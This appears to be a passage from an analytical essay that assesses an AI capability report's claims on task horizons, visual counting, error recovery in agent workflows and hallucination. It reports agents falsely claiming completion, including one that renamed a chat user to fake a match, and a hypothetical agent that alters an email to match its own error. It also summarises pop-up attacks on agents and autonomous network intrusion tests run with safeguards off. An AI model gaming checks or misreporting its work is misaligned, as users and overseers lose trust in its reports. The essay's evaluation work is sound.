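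The data for these areas are less reliable than the software data, as METR acknowledges. *BRIDGE* (2026) criticises the study for relying on rules of thumb for each benchmark and on strong assumptions about how the tasks are built, both of which become less safe as tasks become more varied and open-ended. It instead estimates how long a task takes a person from how well AI models do on it, after calibrating the scale on tasks with known human times. This would save a lot of expensive timing, but it assumes that tasks that are hard for models take people a long time. There are many exceptions, such as some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds and models fail.

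### Can agents carry out multi-day projects?

The Report's table lists multi-day projects among the things AI cannot do independently. If a working day is eight hours, the shortest such project takes about 16 hours. The statement was correct by a wide margin when Bengio and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in late 2025, because METR's highest published 50% horizon was then just under three hours, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

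The Report's statement no longer holds for software tasks with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. A 50% horizon of about 40 hours is well over 16 hours, and would still exceed it if METR had overestimated the horizon by a factor of two. If the Report means that agents cannot do such work *reliably*, the statement probably still holds, because an 80% horizon of four to ten hours is at most a little more than one working day.

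The answer also depends on what counts as a project. Work that takes a contractor forty hours may take someone who knows the code less than a day. This fits rather well with OpenAI's report in November 2026 that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By that measure, the 50% horizon for an AI company's real work is closer to half a day than to a week.

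Projects also require deciding what is worth doing, and the November results on this were poor. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was in the Report's writing group, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the new tests and said much more work was needed.

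Two other evaluations from the same month fit this pattern. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Agents can now finish some jobs that would take a newcomer several days, but someone still has to choose the job, describe it clearly and arrange a way to check the result.

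## Testing whether models can count objects and reason about space

The Report's examples of simple tasks that leading systems get wrong include counting the objects in an image and reasoning about physical space. The Report bases this finding on two studies, one from 2024 and one from 2025, that tested vision-language models (language models that accept pictures as well as text).

### How a picture reaches a language model

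A language model works on a sequence of tokens, so a picture must be converted into a sequence too. Software first cuts the picture into small square patches. A separate network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a step called projection converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches along with the user's question.

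*Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* links models' failures at counting and judging relative position to two common design choices. The first is the use of encoders modelled on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. A caption such as "sheep in a field" rarely gives the number of sheep, so an encoder can do well in training without recording the number. The second is flattening the picture into a single line of tokens. If a picture is 24 patches wide, a patch's right-hand neighbour comes next in the line, but the patch directly below comes 24 places later. The model has to learn that both are equally close.

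The other explanation is that the encoder preserves the detail but the language model doesn't use it. The model's training data contains many statements that dogs have four legs, so it would answer "four" whatever the picture shows. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a better encoder would do little for a model that doesn't use the encoder's output.

### Mazes, maps and grids

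Wang, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?*, wrote a set of spatial questions that a person could answer from either a picture or a text. There were four tasks:

- On a map of invented shops, say which direction one shop lies from another, or how many shops lie in a given direction. The text version lists the direction between each pair.
- In a maze with the route marked in blue, count the turns between start and exit. The text version draws the maze in keyboard characters.
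- In a grid of animal pictures, count the rabbits or name the animal in a certain cell. The text version writes out each row in words.
- Answer similar questions about real photographs, which come with captions of more than 1,000 words on average.

Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Given only the picture, most of the open models did little better than that on the map and the maze. The text version didn't help much there either, so poor vision cannot be the whole explanation. The text clearly helped on the grid, where Mistral-7B, a language model without vision, scored 62.1% from the text, while a vision-language model built on it scored 47.1% from the picture.

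Surprisingly, some models did better when the researchers supplied both versions and then removed or replaced the picture. LLaVA-1.6-34B gained 20 points on the grid when they removed the picture. On the maze, another model gained 6.5 points when they replaced the picture with random noise, and several models improved when given a picture of the wrong maze.

These results are not as bad as they sound, because the text already contained everything needed to answer and the picture could only distract. The gap between picture and text is more informative. GPT-4V gained 25.6 points on the grid when it got the text as well as the picture. GPT-4o scored 98.9% with both, so it could evidently count rabbits when the text gave their positions.

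Wang and colleagues suggest that these models in effect translate the picture into language and reason only in language, and that a person's written description is a better translation. This explanation fits the grid results well but the maze results less well, because many models failed the maze with either version. The study predates reasoning systems and was about a year and a half old when the Report came out, so the Report's claim about late 2025 depends mostly on the newer study.

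### Dogs with five legs

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one detail in pictures of familiar things. They gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, took stars off flags and removed a row from a Sudoku board. They then asked five models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models, all leading systems in spring 2025, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

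Every model answered every question correctly on 66 unaltered pictures, but average accuracy was 17% on the 1,392 altered test images, which include each picture at three sizes.

| Test images | Correct answers | Answers that matched the expected one |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2% | 94% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6% | 93% |
| National flags | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces in the starting position | 26% | 68% |
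| Rows and columns of game boards | 2% | 93% |
| Grids with one cell that breaks the pattern | 22% | 43% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 51% | 49% |

The 17% average overstates the models' ability because it includes yes-or-no questions about illusions, on which guessing scores 50%. On the six counting tasks alone, the average was 11%.

The wrong answers usually matched an expected number. When the models miscounted an animal's legs, they gave the normal number 96% of the time. The expectation can also come from the image rather than from training. Vo and colleagues invented the patterns in the grids, yet more than half of the wrong answers gave the number that the surrounding cells implied.

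Obvious remedies improved accuracy only slightly. Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised it by two points, asking them to double-check raised it by three, and tripling the width of the images raised it by about three. When the researchers put the normal and the altered animal side by side and asked whether they had the same number of legs, the models correctly answered no only 12% of the time. Removing the background helped more, raising average accuracy to 38%, probably because it left fewer clues to what the object was.

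People can do the animal task if they have time to look. Vo and colleagues showed animals to 78 volunteers. Given two seconds, the volunteers answered correctly for 94% of the altered animals. Given a fifth of a second, they answered correctly for about half, and about a third of their answers were the expected number. People seem to have the same bias at a glance and to lose it when they look properly.

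### Was the detail lost or overruled?

A model would answer "four" for a five-legged animal if information about the fifth leg never reached it, or if it received that information but didn't use it. To distinguish these cases, Vo and colleagues used linear probing on LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. They recorded the numbers the model computes at three stages and trained a simple classifier on each set to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones. If the classifier succeeds, the information must be present at that stage. They repeated the test with pictures of four or five plain rectangles, because neither number of rectangles is more typical.

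| Stage | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Classifier after projection | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Classifier on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The encoder kept the information about the fifth leg, and most of it reached the language model's last layer, but the model still answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. This is strong evidence that an expectation of four legs, rather than lost detail, caused the failure in this model.

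The classifier result is weaker evidence about the leading models, because LLaVA-OneVision-S has a tiny language model, with half a billion parameters, and outsiders can't probe closed models such as o3 in the same way. The classifier's task may also have been easier than counting legs. An image generator added the fifth legs, and if its edits left other traces in the pictures, the classifier could have learned to detect those instead.

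Expectation also doesn't explain all the errors, since the model was wrong about a third of the rectangles, where it had nothing to expect. An experiment with o4-mini also suggests this. Researchers showed it labelled examples of a normal and an altered animal, then warned it that the next one had an unusual number of legs. The share of expected answers fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%. Most of its answers were now other wrong numbers, so o4-mini apparently couldn't count the legs even when it had stopped assuming there were four. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, so the mix of causes seems to differ a good deal between models.

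The most successful remedy was to make the model find each object before counting. Molmo-72B, an open model trained to mark the positions of objects, counted the altered animals' legs correctly 90% of the time when it marked them first. But telling the five leading models to locate each leg first raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Diagnosing a single wrong answer

Suppose a tester shows a model a dog with five legs and asks for the number. The answer expected from memory is four and the correct count is five. An answer of six would at least rule out memory as the source, but the model will probably say four. The tester can then try three checks:

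1. Show the same dog with its normal four legs. If the model gets this wrong too, it has a more basic problem than expectation.
2. Replace the picture with a description: two legs at the front, two at the back and one in the middle. If the model now says five, it can do the sum, and the fault lies in how it handles the picture. If it still says four, it has made a reasoning error, because it had all the facts in writing.
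3. Bring back the altered picture and ask the model to list every leg, with its position, before giving a total. A list of four legs is a perception error. A list of five legs followed by a total of four is a reasoning error.

The second check applies Wang and colleagues' comparison of text and picture to a single item. *StateSight* (2026) used a method similar to the third check on a set of spatial puzzles, classifying wrong answers by the models' written reasoning. Misreading the image was the most common error, ahead of choosing a wrong approach to the problem.

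Neither check can show why a model listed only four legs. The encoder may have lost the fifth leg, or the language model may have written down the number dogs normally have. The model's written working is also an imperfect record of how it reached the answer. Finding the cause requires a probe like Vo and colleagues', which needs access to the model's internal numbers.

### Humanity's First Exam

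*Humanity's First Exam*, a more recent paper from Google (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models for such failures on 544 questions that most people find easy, some in text alone and some with pictures. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

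Each family of four questions contains an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model succeeded consistently across both repeated attempts and the variants in a family. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the most consistent.

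A stricter rule lowers any imperfect score. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors strike at random, its chance of getting four answers in a row right is

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

and its chance of getting sixteen in a row right is only 61%. An average of 86% therefore doesn't reveal any weakness beyond the original error rate of about 3%. It does show what that rate means for someone who wants to automate a job and not check every result. Weaker models fared much worse. For the least consistent one, there was a gap of 80 points between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time.

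The researchers kept an original question only if some model had failed it, so these percentages do not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. In May and June 2026, they tried each candidate question four times on each of five models and dropped it if every answer was correct. They also wanted questions where a failure would look absurd. Both criteria make the exam harder for AI than a random collection of easy questions. But a question needed only one wrong answer in twenty attempts to meet the first criterion, and the five models included the lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Many of the questions may never have been difficult for the best systems, so those systems' high scores in November do not prove rapid progress.

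Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, though that share depends partly on how many of the questions have pictures. The mix of questions less easily explains why extra inference-time compute helped far less on visual questions than on text and symbolic ones. This makes sense if the error happens before the reasoning starts, since a model that has misread a sign can spend the extra compute reasoning about the wrong letters.

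Vo and colleagues had found something similar. In the reasoning systems they examined, accuracy on the altered images rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then declined. Tools that let a model re-examine an image helped more. When o4-mini could crop and enlarge the images with code, it did so for only 30% of the questions, but it answered about half of those correctly, compared with 25% overall.

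### Has the failure gone?

Some spatial tests had become much easier for the best systems before the Report's cut-off. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) reports in its full title that "only top reasoning models" can solve its tasks. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which counted the pieces on altered chessboards correctly 85% of the time, about twice as often as o3 and o4-mini, but was correct only 5% of the time on the animals.

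Leading models still do poorly on other tests. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 items that require scanning a picture or following a line through it, including several kinds of counting. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved nine items (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 solved three. With only 85 items, GPT-5.5's true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%, which is still far below the human average.

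The gap between models and people is smaller in *SpatiaLab* (2026), which has questions about depth, orientation, navigation and similar topics in realistic scenes. The best model, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.9% on open-ended questions, while people scored 64.9%. People got about a third of these questions wrong, although the Report calls such tasks seemingly straightforward.

The evidence on the newest models is mostly examples rather than scores. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a test that Elorian, an AI company, built with Scale AI. One question is whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf shown in a photograph. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each answered no on all three attempts. A less clear item uses a painting of a traveller on a winding track. The official answer is that he entered from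 the bottom edge, and the models were marked wrong for answering the lower left. Elorian chose these examples for display, so they show that the failures exist but not how common they are. A larger collection, *HumanSightBench* (2026), has 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, and it also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

The bias towards the expected answer also appears in newer tests. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested how well GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 count things in normal and altered pictures. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 93.2% on the normal pictures to 15.1% on the altered ones, where it gave the expected answer 84.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 19.5%. Both models date from 2025, so these figures don't show whether the newest systems have the same bias.

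The Report's finding therefore still holds, but it now needs narrower wording. The best models usually count correctly in ordinary pictures. They remain unreliable when they must trace something through a picture step by step, and probably also when a picture shows something unusual.

How much this matters depends on the job. *Seeing What Is Actually There* also tested GPT-5 on altered pictures from several fields. The model answered correctly on 85% of the industrial pictures but only 32% of the medical ones, where two-thirds of its answers described what the picture would normally show. It scored only 61% on the unaltered medical pictures, so some of the trouble was a general lack of skill at reading them. But doctors usually order a scan because something may be abnormal, so a model that tends to report the normal case is badly suited to reading scans.

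## Testing whether agents recover from errors in long workflows

Bengio and colleagues list "recovering from basic errors in longer workflows" among the simple tasks that are hard for leading systems. They also say that agents often lose track of their progress as tasks get longer and cannot reliably handle unexpected inputs. Most of the tests behind these claims measured whether an agent finished its task, not specifically whether it recovered from a mistake.

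### What repair is worth

Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right and a task has 100 steps. If a single error ruins the task, the chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now suppose the agent also repairs 80% of its errors. The chance that a step goes wrong for good falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of success rises to

0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

Repairing four errors in five is therefore worth as much as making only a fifth as many.

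Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around. They ask how many steps H a task can have if an agent with step accuracy p is to succeed at a share s of such tasks:

H = ln s / ln p

At a success rate of 50%, a model with a step accuracy of 99% can complete a task of 69 steps, and one with 99.9% can complete 693. This gain of less than one percentage point makes tasks ten times as long possible, though it looks negligible on a test of short tasks. The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, this 18-fold difference corresponds to step accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.8%.

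All these calculations assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. The formula also assumes that the agent never repairs its errors. My figure of 82% assumes that a repair fully undoes an error's effects and needs no extra steps that could go wrong.

### When one mistake makes the next likelier

The independence assumption is doubtful because an agent usually has a record of its earlier steps in its context. If that record is full of mistakes, the most likely continuation for a model trained to predict text may be another mistake.

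Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

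To separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of length, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. The more errors this history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models handled a long, error-free history almost perfectly, but errors still made them less accurate. Telling models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns from the history helped.

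This can undo much of the benefit of repair. Suppose an agent repairs its first error, but the error stays in the record and raises the error rate from 1% to 5% for the rest of the task. The agent can succeed by making no error at all, or by repairing the first one and surviving the remaining steps at the higher rate:

0.366 + 0.296 ≈ 0.66

The chance of success falls from 82% to 66%, although the agent still repairs 80% of its errors.

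The effect was largely absent in reasoning systems. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 as before, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, but an agent that has to build on its earlier results can't ignore them so easily.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) suggests that having models write down their progress and read it back is a partial remedy. Models that did this while only adding one to a counter at each step kept the count where the harder running total had broken down. The paper also describes an experiment with 196 interdependent tool calls, in which a model lost track of a round number it had not written down.

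### A simulated software company

The Report's evidence on workplace tasks comes partly from *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), which tested agents in a simulated software company. The company had internal websites for code, documents, project planning and chat, and a language model played the colleagues. Agents were given 175 tasks, including programming, project management, personnel work and finance. Each task had several checkpoints worth points, and an agent completed the task only if it passed all of them. A second score gave partial credit, with half based on the share of points earned and half on full completion, so four points out of five earned 0.4 and five out of five earned 1.

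The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. These figures imply that it earned about 48% of all points but only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed, so its typical failure was not a single slip near the end.

The failures also look systematic rather than random. Gemini took 27 steps per task on average, and 96% accuracy per step would be enough to produce a 30% success rate. But models did much worse on tasks that involved the chat or the online office software, and worse on administration and finance than on programming. An agent that can't operate a website will fail at the same point every time, however carefully it performs the other steps.

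The choice of scaffold also affected the results. With GPT-4o, one scaffold completed 8.6% of the tasks and another 4.0%, a difference of eight tasks. The weaker scaffold delegated web browsing to a separate agent, which often ran out of steps. When the main agent sent the browsing agent back with a revised plan, it often failed to resume where it had stopped. This directly supports the Report's remark about agents losing track of their progress.

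Xu and colleagues could not afford to have people do the same tasks, so there is no human score to compare with the 30%. Some of the failures may be due to unclear tasks or faulty grading.

### Office tasks with scattered instructions

*OdysseyBench* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) did include a human comparison. Its 602 tasks involve Word, Excel, PDF files, e-mail and calendars. The agent gets a brief goal and has to find the details in a chat history that covers at least five days and includes small talk. About half the tasks are adapted from an older benchmark, and AI agents generated the rest.

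OpenAI's o3 completed 56% of the adapted tasks and 61% of the new ones. Two people completed 91% of a random sample of the new tasks. The published percentages are consistent with 32 out of 35 tasks, a small sample, so the human rate is uncertain, but it is very probably well above o3's.

o3's success rate fell from 73% with one application to 30% with three on the adapted tasks, but only from 68% to 59% on the new tasks. Longer tasks give more chances for error, so I compared these drops with those expected at a constant error rate, based on the benchmark's average step counts.

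| | Steps, one application | Steps, three applications | Predicted success with three | Actual success with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted tasks | 6.3 | 12.7 | 53% | 30% |
| New tasks | 7.8 | 11.7 | 56% | 59% |

Length alone can account for the drop on the new tasks, but not on the adapted ones. Either coordinating three applications makes each step harder, or the adapted tasks have other problems. AI judges reviewed the collection and found that 81% of the adapted tasks gave the agent all the information it needed, compared with 94% of the new ones. Human reviewers also edited the tasks, but some of o3's failures on the adapted ones may still be due to flaws in the tasks.

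Wang and colleagues read through failed attempts and found four main causes: the agent overlooked a file, left out a required action, used the wrong tool or planned badly. In one case, the agent missed a mention of the file of training manuals it was supposed to read. These are good examples of agents losing information in a long history. But a program graded only the final files, so the scores don't show how often an agent made a mistake and then corrected it.

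### Making a new plan after every step

Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a possible remedy in *Plan-and-Act*. A planner model breaks a request into broad steps, and an executor model turns each step into clicks and typing. If the request is to follow the top contributor to a software project, the planner might write "open the list of contributors" and then "find the top one and follow them". After the executor has opened the list, the planner can write a new plan that includes the top contributor's name.

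Replanning gives the agent a chance to recover. If a search returns nothing, an agent with a fixed plan may carry on as if the search had worked, while one that replans can try other search terms. The researchers tested the method on 165 web tasks, using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, in both roles.

| | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| No planner | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained planner | 14.2% | 23.6% |
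| Trained planner, one plan at the start | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| Trained planner, new plan after every step | 44.2% | 53.9% |
| The same, with written reasoning | Not tested | 57.6% |

The untrained planner made the trained executor considerably worse, so a bad plan can be worse than no plan. Replanning added about 15 points with the untrained executor and 10 with the trained one. Ten points is only 17 tasks, but the gain is more credible because both executors improved. Some of it may come from the extra replanning examples used to train the planner. Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that making a new plan after every action is slow.

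The study is rather weak evidence for a lasting limit on AI. The ordinary open model it tested was bad at long web tasks, but training and better scaffolding raised its success rate almost sixfold.

*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) adds a way to detect errors. The planner and the executor each describe the current screen. If their descriptions conflict, both check the screen again without being told which is right. This check can't catch a mistake that both make, and Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way.

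### Can a simple pop-up derail a task?

To illustrate the trouble agents have with unexpected inputs, the Report says that "even a simple website pop-up ad can derail an entire task". Its source, *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024), tested five leading models of 2024 with pop-ups designed to mislead AI agents, not simple advertisements. On average, the agents clicked on the pop-ups 86% of the time, and their success rate on tasks fell by 47%. People would usually have recognised the pop-ups and ignored them.

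This is good evidence that agents of that generation were easy to attack, but it does not support a claim about ordinary pop-ups, which are not designed to fool agents.

*Caution for the Environment* (2024) comes closer because it studied distracting content that was not malicious. According to the summary in *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), both general and specialised agents were susceptible to it, and better perception alone did not consistently help. But the study judged single actions as correct, distracted or invalid, and an agent that clicks on the wrong thing once may still finish its task.

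The best support comes from TheAgentCompany, which the Report already cites for other purposes. The company's document site showed a welcome message that visitors could close by clicking an "x". On many tasks, an agent that read web pages as text failed to close the message and got stuck. An agent that looked at images of the pages had less trouble. The Report's sentence is therefore true of at least one agent, but it cites the wrong study.

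### What to record besides the final result

An agent that gets 99.8% of its steps right and never repairs an error will finish 82% of 100-step tasks. So will an agent that gets 99% right and repairs 80% of its errors. But the second agent is less safe to use, because some errors can't be undone. If every error were irreversible, like sending the wrong figure to a customer, the second agent would finish only 37% of tasks, while the first would still finish 82%.

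A tester can only tell such agents apart by recording what happens during the task. Suppose an agent has to collect three figures from e-mails, add them in a spreadsheet and report the total. At step 6, it copies 1,540 as 1,450.

The tester should first note where the error occurred. If an agent makes a mistake in a running total, its later additions may all be correct even though they start from a wrong number. Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if it follows properly from the state before it, even when that state is wrong. Otherwise one copying error could be counted as half a dozen.

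The tester should next record whether the agent noticed the error. Reopening the e-mail is better evidence of this than writing that the total looks odd. Finally, the tester should compare what the agent did with what it reported.

| What the agent does after step 6 | Total | Agent's report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the e-mail again and corrects the figure | Right | Finished | Repair |
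| Sees that something is wrong, can't find it and says so | Wrong | Not finished | Honest failure |
| Notices nothing | Wrong | Finished | False completion by mistake |
| Notices, and changes the e-mail to match the spreadsheet | Wrong | Finished | False completion by a shortcut |

A pass-or-fail score does not distinguish between the last three outcomes. They are very different for users, who learn that the work needs attention only from the honest failure.

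Xu and colleagues saw both kinds of false completion. In one task, an agent asked a colleague who to introduce itself to next. The colleague named someone, and the agent treated the task as finished without contacting her. In another, an agent could not find the person it was supposed to question on the company chat, so it renamed another user to match. A grading program that checked only the recipient's name could have passed the agent.

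Waiting for an agent to make its own errors is an inefficient way to measure how well it recovers from them. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, 37% of its 100-step runs will contain no errors, so those runs can't be used to measure recovery. A tester can plant a mistake instead, much as Sinha and colleagues did with their invented answers. But a planted mistake may be easier or harder to notice than one the agent would make itself.

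### What agents could do by December 2026

Some of the clearest recent results on long, unaided work come from cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step range called The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, progress that a test of final success alone would not have measured.

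Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that explicitly includes recovery from failures partway through an attack. The average success rate rose from 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for its newer GPT-6 Astra, which still failed about two times in five.

On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in.

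GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The model's quickest run took five hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power.

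A count of completed runs doesn't show how many mistakes the models made and repaired. But an agent probably couldn't work for over five hours and succeed every time if basic errors regularly made it fail. If a run takes 300 steps, even a 74% success rate allows only about one fatal, unrepaired error per thousand steps.

The result is less informative about work in which mistakes have serious consequences. Nobody is defending the network, so after a failed attempt the model has lost little more than time and can try something else. A real intruder who makes a mistake may lose access for good. The AI Security Institute noted that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

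The Report's finding was fair for 2025 agents, but it is now too broad. The best agents can recover well enough to finish long technical tasks when they get clear feedback and can try again. The evidence on office work comes from 2024 and 2025 models, so it can't show how well the newest ones would do. Office work is also a harder test of recovery in one respect, because the agent may get no sign that anything is wrong. For example, an agent that enters a wrong password gets an error immediately, but it may get none if it types 1,450 instead of 1,540 into a spreadsheet.

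## Testing for false statements, weaker languages and failures in physical work

A *hallucination* is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Bengio and colleagues give invented citations and biographies as examples, and write in the Report's table that AI cannot avoid false statements in text "with very high reliability". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for lead author Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

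### Why models guess

Models make false statements partly because of pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never read. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once is a standard estimate of how much a sample has missed, because if many birthdays appeared only once, many others probably didn't appear at all.

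They also prove a more general result. Suppose someone uses the model to sort true statements from false ones in a list with equal numbers of each. The model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, provided that its probabilities are well calibrated and possible false statements far outnumber true ones. Birthdays meet the second condition, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. If the model can only guess when sorting, it will be wrong nearly every time it writes.

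A model could still avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame scoring for the fact that later training doesn't teach it to. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Take a guess that is 25% likely to be right, like a blind guess on a GPQA question with four options. Its expected score is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25

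which beats the zero for admitting ignorance. If each error costs a point, the expected score becomes

0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5

and the model should decline to answer. At a confidence of p, the expected score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so answering pays only above 50%.

The effect on a ranking can be large. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right.

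| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 70 |
| False answers | 0 | 30 |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 70 |
| Score with one point off per error | 60 | 40 |

Kalai and colleagues want ordinary benchmarks to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points per error. A threshold of 90% means a penalty of nine points, and 75% means three (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three). Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards creates the same incentive to guess if it rewards only correct final answers.

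The argument shows that an incentive exists, but not how many hallucinations it causes. The four researchers, three of whom work at OpenAI, put much of the blame on the people who design public tests. But developers can penalise errors in their own training without waiting for those tests to change.

### How often the best models are wrong

An accuracy score usually doesn't measure how often a model makes false statements. Claude Fable 5.2 missed a quarter of Humanity's Last Exam, and those misses could in principle be all false answers or all admissions of ignorance.

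The rate also depends heavily on the questions. The best models got 2% to 4% of Humanity's First Exam wrong, and GPT-6 Astra got 2% to 8% of the unpublished physics problems wrong. Neither figure is a good estimate for everyday use, because the tests don't require citations or biographies.

Reasoning removes some kinds of error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either two or three each time. The reasoning system DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. Web search also helps, but when it finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards guessing.

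The item in the Report's table is about whole texts, a stricter standard than single answers. Errors add up over a text as they do over an agent's steps. If a model gets 99% of its claims right and its errors are independent, a biography with 50 claims will be free of false statements only about 61% of the time. The best models still get a few per cent of easy questions wrong, so this item very probably still holds.

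### A detail about small kiwis

Bengio and colleagues also write that models can become much less accurate at maths when a problem includes irrelevant information. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study carried out mainly at Apple, provides the best-known evidence. The researchers turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school maths questions, into templates with replaceable names and numbers, then generated 50 versions from each. For one variant of the test, they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

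In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and got 185.

| Model | Without the extra clause | With it |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
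| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

The early reasoning system o1-preview lost the least, but its 15-point drop is still large for primary-school maths. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem first, without the clause, made little difference except to a few weaker models. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason formally.

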